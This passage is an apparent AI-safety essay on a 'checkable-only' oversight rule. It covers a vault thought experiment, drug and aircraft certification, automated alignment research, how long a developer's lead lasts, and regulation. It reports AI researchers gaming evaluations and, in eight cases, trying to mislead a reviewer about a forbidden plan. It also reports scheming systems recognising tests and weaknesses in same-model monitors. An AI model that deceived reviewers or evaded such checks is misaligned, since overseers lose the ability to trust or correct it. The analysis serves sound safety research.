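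This weakens the reply to Christiano. The same training that makes AI good at tasks people can verify will also produce systems that score very well on tests that cover only part of what people want. A company that accepted the score could use those systems immediately, while an overseer following the rule would still have to investigate whatever the test left out.

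## Where a checkable-only rule could last

How long a developer can keep to the checkable-only rule depends on how much the rule holds the developer back and on what rivals do in the meantime. The disadvantage is smallest where rivals have to wait for the same checks.

### Products that everyone has to test

In the United States and Europe, a company generally can't sell a new medicine until clinical trials have shown that it works and is acceptably safe, but nobody has to know how it works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of why it helps. If an AI proposed a molecule for reasons no chemist could follow, a company could test it in the same trials as any other. Following the checkable-only rule would put that company at very little disadvantage, because its rivals' molecules would have to go through trials too.

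Like the vault owner's test with a glass stone, these trials can miss problems. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. If ten million people later took the drug, 10,000 might suffer it.

A trial may also measure the wrong thing. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were a sign that these patients might die. In 1989, researchers reported that patients taking the drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo. The treated patients' heart recordings had still improved, much as the vault's footage can look perfect after the diamond is gone.

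Engineers commonly design airliners to keep the risk of a failure that would destroy the aircraft below one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take more than 100,000 years to fly that long, so no programme of test flights could confirm the figure. Regulators therefore require manufacturers to analyse the design and show what would happen if each part failed. An AI could still propose the shape of a wing, because engineers can calculate the forces on it, but a flight controller whose behaviour nobody could predict would be much harder to certify.

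Analysis can fail too. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. The pilots of two flights, in 2018 and 2019, could not, and 346 people died. The assessment relied on a false premise about pilots, just as the vault's overseer lacks a premise about computer memory.

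The vault is more like an airliner than a medicine, because the owner has only one diamond and no practical number of trials would show that a plan fails less than once in 100,000 attempts. Trials like those used to approve drugs suit plans that people can try on a few cases and abandon if they go wrong. They are less suited to software, which, unlike a molecule, can contain instructions that take effect only after the trial ends.

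### Using the rule for a limited time

The rule might not have to last for ever. Christiano and colleagues describe a hope they have heard from AI optimists that ELK may become a serious problem only with systems far more capable than people. Until then, developers could use weaker systems on tasks that people can break into pieces they understand. Those systems could help people reach a safer and more stable position, perhaps by solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

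Christiano and his co-authors did not want people to have to rely on this hope if AI progressed quickly or governments and companies failed to coordinate. They wanted to remove the economic incentive to take risks, even if AI systems that nobody understands turned out to be extremely useful. The temporary strategy leaves that incentive in place, so its supporters have to finish the work before somebody takes those risks.

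The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the strategy in more detail in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Its goal is an AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such a system is no harder than building a safe *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build this system first and use its help.

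This is promising for the checkable-only rule because the overseer would have to judge research at the level of human experts, which is much easier than judging a superintelligence's plans. People could also keep supervising after the AI became a better researcher than they were. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that the research could proceed automatically while people evaluated it and stepped in when they found a problem. A strict overseer couldn't allow this for experiments that might do harm before she checked them, but she could for calculations and literature reviews.

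The strategy also requires the research to produce something useful. If it produced a reliable way of eliciting latent knowledge, people could stop relying on the rule. Otherwise, it might still produce convincing evidence that more capable systems would be dangerous, which could persuade rivals to slow down. The worst outcome would be research that convinced people that a dangerous system was safe.

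### Whether people can check alignment research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. They judge "number go up" research mainly by whether some measurement has improved, such as how often a model cheats on a task. "Normal science" involves more judgement, but researchers can test an interpretation against new experiments or check the mathematics. In "conceptual" research, as in philosophy, people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. Alignment research includes all three, and he is much less confident that people can evaluate the conceptual part. He plans to automate the other two kinds first and use the results to improve the methods for judging conceptual work.

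There is now good evidence that AI can do the most measurable part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, including deception and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five copies worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained a model for about half an hour at a time, and sent it to a separate evaluator.

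For each benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, the evaluator calculated

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved. It then combined the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes the appropriate root. A method that greatly improved two benchmarks but left a third unchanged would score zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting the peculiarities of one test.

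For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen, and in most cases it did well in longer simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The AI researchers' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans made proposals for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the AI's result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

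To keep the work checkable, the experiment required each AI researcher to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the paper with the code. But the monitors were also copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so errors that researchers and monitors alike were prone to could get through. A later review, which also relied on Claude, confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported method. This is encouraging, though how much cheating the review missed is unknown, and Chen and colleagues say that their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

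An overseer can confirm from these results that a model deceives people less often on certain tests, but not that it will be honest in general, just as footage of a diamond doesn't prove that the diamond is there. The experimenters chose failures with good benchmarks, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a task that is much harder to supervise. The experiment therefore doesn't test the part of alignment research that would make the rule unnecessary.

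On more open-ended questions, AI systems have had trouble doing good research at all. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using AI models, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

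The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their equipment and running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect unfamiliar data. When those failed, it concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

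The faults were obvious to experts, which is partly good news for the checkable-only rule. AI reviewers found many of them too, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether that tool could identify poor work or would have rejected any paper. The human reviewers had also spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. An overseer would rarely have that expertise in every question her AI was working on. Two papers are also too few to show how often AI research fails or how often reviewers would miss a subtler mistake.

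*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the hardest thing to check is the conclusion people draw from all the research. Before releasing a new system, its developers need an overall estimate of how likely it is to be *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. They can't put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well these predict its behaviour elsewhere.

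That judgement can be wrong even if every experiment is sound and the AI researchers are not scheming. Suppose people start out thinking the new system is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the system is not scheming. If the papers provide independent evidence, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption about how AI systems behave, they may provide no more evidence than one paper would. The odds are then only 2 to 1, which leaves a one in three chance that the system is scheming. An overseer could check each paper correctly, miss the shared assumption, and so approve the release.

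Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are likely to share those errors, and they can produce more papers than anyone has time to compare. One remedy the researchers suggest is to have an AI replace a large body of work with a few new studies that capture most of that work's findings. This would give the overseer less to check, provided she could tell whether the new studies had left out anything important.

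Carlsmith would supplement direct checks with evidence about how the AI produced its work. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could have invented it. Researchers could train an AI on physics problems they can mark, see whether it does well on slightly harder ones, and estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't mark. Such evidence may well be necessary for conceptual research. But an overseer who accepts an unverified answer because of the AI's record is no longer following the checkable-only rule, so the plan needs a different safeguard for some of its most important work.

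A comment on Carlsmith's essay raises another difficulty. Developers can ultimately use objective measures such as revenue to tell whether they are making AI more capable, but they have to rely on fallible human judgement to assess alignment. A developer who followed the rule might therefore approve plenty of work that made its AI more capable while rejecting much of the research needed to make it safe. To prevent this, the developer would have to deliberately limit work on capabilities, even though people could check it.

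### How long a lead lasts

The temporary strategy needs time, and a developer who is ahead has some to spare. Suppose a careful developer is L months ahead of its nearest rival and progresses at a fraction r of the rival's speed. After t months, the rival has made t months of progress, and the careful developer is at L + rt. The rival catches up when t = L + rt, so the lead lasts

t = L / (1 − r) months.

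In that time, the careful developer makes rL / (1 − r) months of progress, measured at the rival's speed. For a lead of four months:

| Speed compared with the rival | Months until the rival catches up | Progress made in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 months' worth |
| 80% | 20 | 16 months' worth |
| 50% | 8 | 4 months' worth |
| 25% | 5.3 | 1.3 months' worth |

If the safety research would take an unrestricted developer 12 months, a careful developer with a four-month lead has to work at no less than 75% of its rival's speed to finish before the rival catches up. The software company that tried to double its engineers' output might have produced only a little over half as much if it had kept up its old standard of human comments. A developer slowed that much would lose a four-month lead in about nine months. This is only a rough estimate, because the number of changes to a program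 is a poor measure of research progress.

The formula also assumes that the rival has to do its own work. If the rival stole the developer's models, the lead could disappear at once. Publishing results would shorten the lead more gradually, although publishing safety research might also make the rival less dangerous.

The speeds may not stay constant either. Carlsmith worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If this doubled the pace of both developers, four months' worth of work would take two months, and the lead would last half as long. The rival might also speed up more than the careful developer, which still has to wait for people to check plans. If the careful developer worked at 80% of the rival's speed for ten months and then at 50%, its four-month lead would last 14 months instead of 20.

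### Agreements and laws

A careful developer wouldn't need a lead over its rivals if they accepted the same restriction. Current rules on human oversight don't impose that restriction, though some overlap with it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose among job applicants. Makers must design these systems so that people can monitor them, interpret their output, override their decisions and stop them. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. But they don't have to work out the consequences of each decision before the system acts, so an employer could comply while using recommendations that nobody could fully explain.

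One EU provision comes closer to the checkable-only rule. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This is practical because people can compare two faces for themselves. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

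In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and outside auditors. An auditor could help confirm that a company was following a checkable-only rule, but the accord doesn't commit the companies to such a rule.

An agreement to follow the rule would be hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that an overseer approved a plan, but not that the overseer understood it. The inspector could submit plans with known flaws and count how many the overseer approves, much as Anthropic did when it inserted dangerous commands into testers' programming sessions. This would expose overseers who approve everything. It would reveal less about how well overseers check a capable AI's plans, because the inspector might not be able to imitate the flaws in those plans.

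Carlsmith considers restraint on AI development extremely important but doubts that a long worldwide pause will be easy to achieve. A smaller agreement could still help. If a careful developer's closest rivals joined, the developer would only need to stay ahead of the next group, which might be a year behind instead of four months. It could then work at 80% of that group's speed and keep its lead for five years.

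### Applying the rule only to dangerous actions

A developer could also lose less speed by applying the rule only where a mistake would be serious or permanent. If the rule halves the speed of a tenth of the work and leaves the rest unaffected, the whole project takes 10% longer. Its relative speed is then 1/1.1, or about 91%, and a four-month lead lasts 44 months. If the rule halved the speed of all the work, the lead would last eight months.

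There is a good case for checking some actions more strictly than others. As Carlsmith points out, developers can try again if a mistake ruins an attempt to train a more capable AI, but they may not get a second chance if there is a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe. In the vault example, demanding a full investigation before the AI turned on an office light would be excessive, but demanding one before it opened the outer door would be reasonable.

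Somebody has to decide which actions are dangerous, though, and that decision can be wrong too. Let m be the share of harmful plans that the owner wrongly classes as minor and carries out without the full check. Let f be the share of the remaining harmful plans that she approves by mistake. The share that gets through is

m + (1 − m)f.

If her full check misses one harmful plan in 100,000 but she wrongly classes one in 100 as minor, about one in 100 gets through. Improving the full check would then make almost no difference. She could easily misclassify the fan plan, because cooling a room and running some fans seem minor and easy to reverse.

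Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI research. An AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the system under test might see the name and realise what the test is for. The choice of file name is easy to reverse. But if nobody noticed the problem, the test result could help to justify releasing a dangerous system, which might be irreversible.

It may be safer to limit what unchecked plans can affect than to judge how serious each one looks. The owner could let her AI experiment freely in a separate building with its own power supply, no connection to the vault's network and nothing valuable inside. She would then check the separation once instead of checking every experiment. In the vault, she could apply the full rule to everything except the few actions she has studied. Both measures depend on her knowledge, since she would not have listed the fans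 as a danger until she learned about vibration. But a new kind of action would at least get a full check by default.

Even actions on the list could be dangerous in combination, such as turning the camera away while the hatch is open. The owner could limit how many unchecked actions the AI takes in a day, or return the vault to a known state each night. This would make it harder for small steps to add up to a large effect, but it would also prevent some useful work.

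### Defending against rivals who do not follow the rule

None of these measures restrains the thief. His AI may find attacks that the owner's overseer would never think of and carry them out faster than she can review a response.

She can make up some of the difference in speed by approving responses in advance. For example, she might decide that if a door opens unexpectedly, a steel shutter falls and the guards receive an alarm. She can test the shutter as often as she likes, and during an attack the vault can respond immediately without using an unchecked plan. If nothing on her list fits, the vault can fall back on another approved response, such as locking every door. A thief who knew this might trigger false alarms until she switched the system off, so she would have to plan for that too.

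A proof about the lock software would also reduce the advantage of a more inventive attacker, because the owner wouldn't have to imagine every way somebody might open both doors at once. This is probably the best case for a defender who follows the rule, though the thief can still attack the wall or a guard.

The owner also has less to fear from a rival who can't turn a single success into lasting power. Christiano and colleagues note that a safe AI needs to plan for the distant future only if it is competing with hostile AI that seeks power over that future. If no AI can gain such power, the safe one can concentrate on people's immediate needs. Strong locks, backups and limits on what any one system controls could help prevent AI from gaining it, and people can check much of that work.

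Attacks on the overseer's own judgement are much harder to defend against. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and makes a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Nothing in the advertisement looks wrong, and she can't find where her thinking went astray. If a rival influenced the vault's overseer this way, she could follow every procedure and still approve plans she would once have rejected.

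Their tentative answer is to have an AI consider many other advertisements the viewer might have seen. If only one of them would have led her to love paperclips, that is a reason to distrust the change. They acknowledge that reliable answers about what would have happened may be hard to get. The method is also of little use under the checkable-only rule, because the overseer would have to trust the AI's claims about futures that never occurred.
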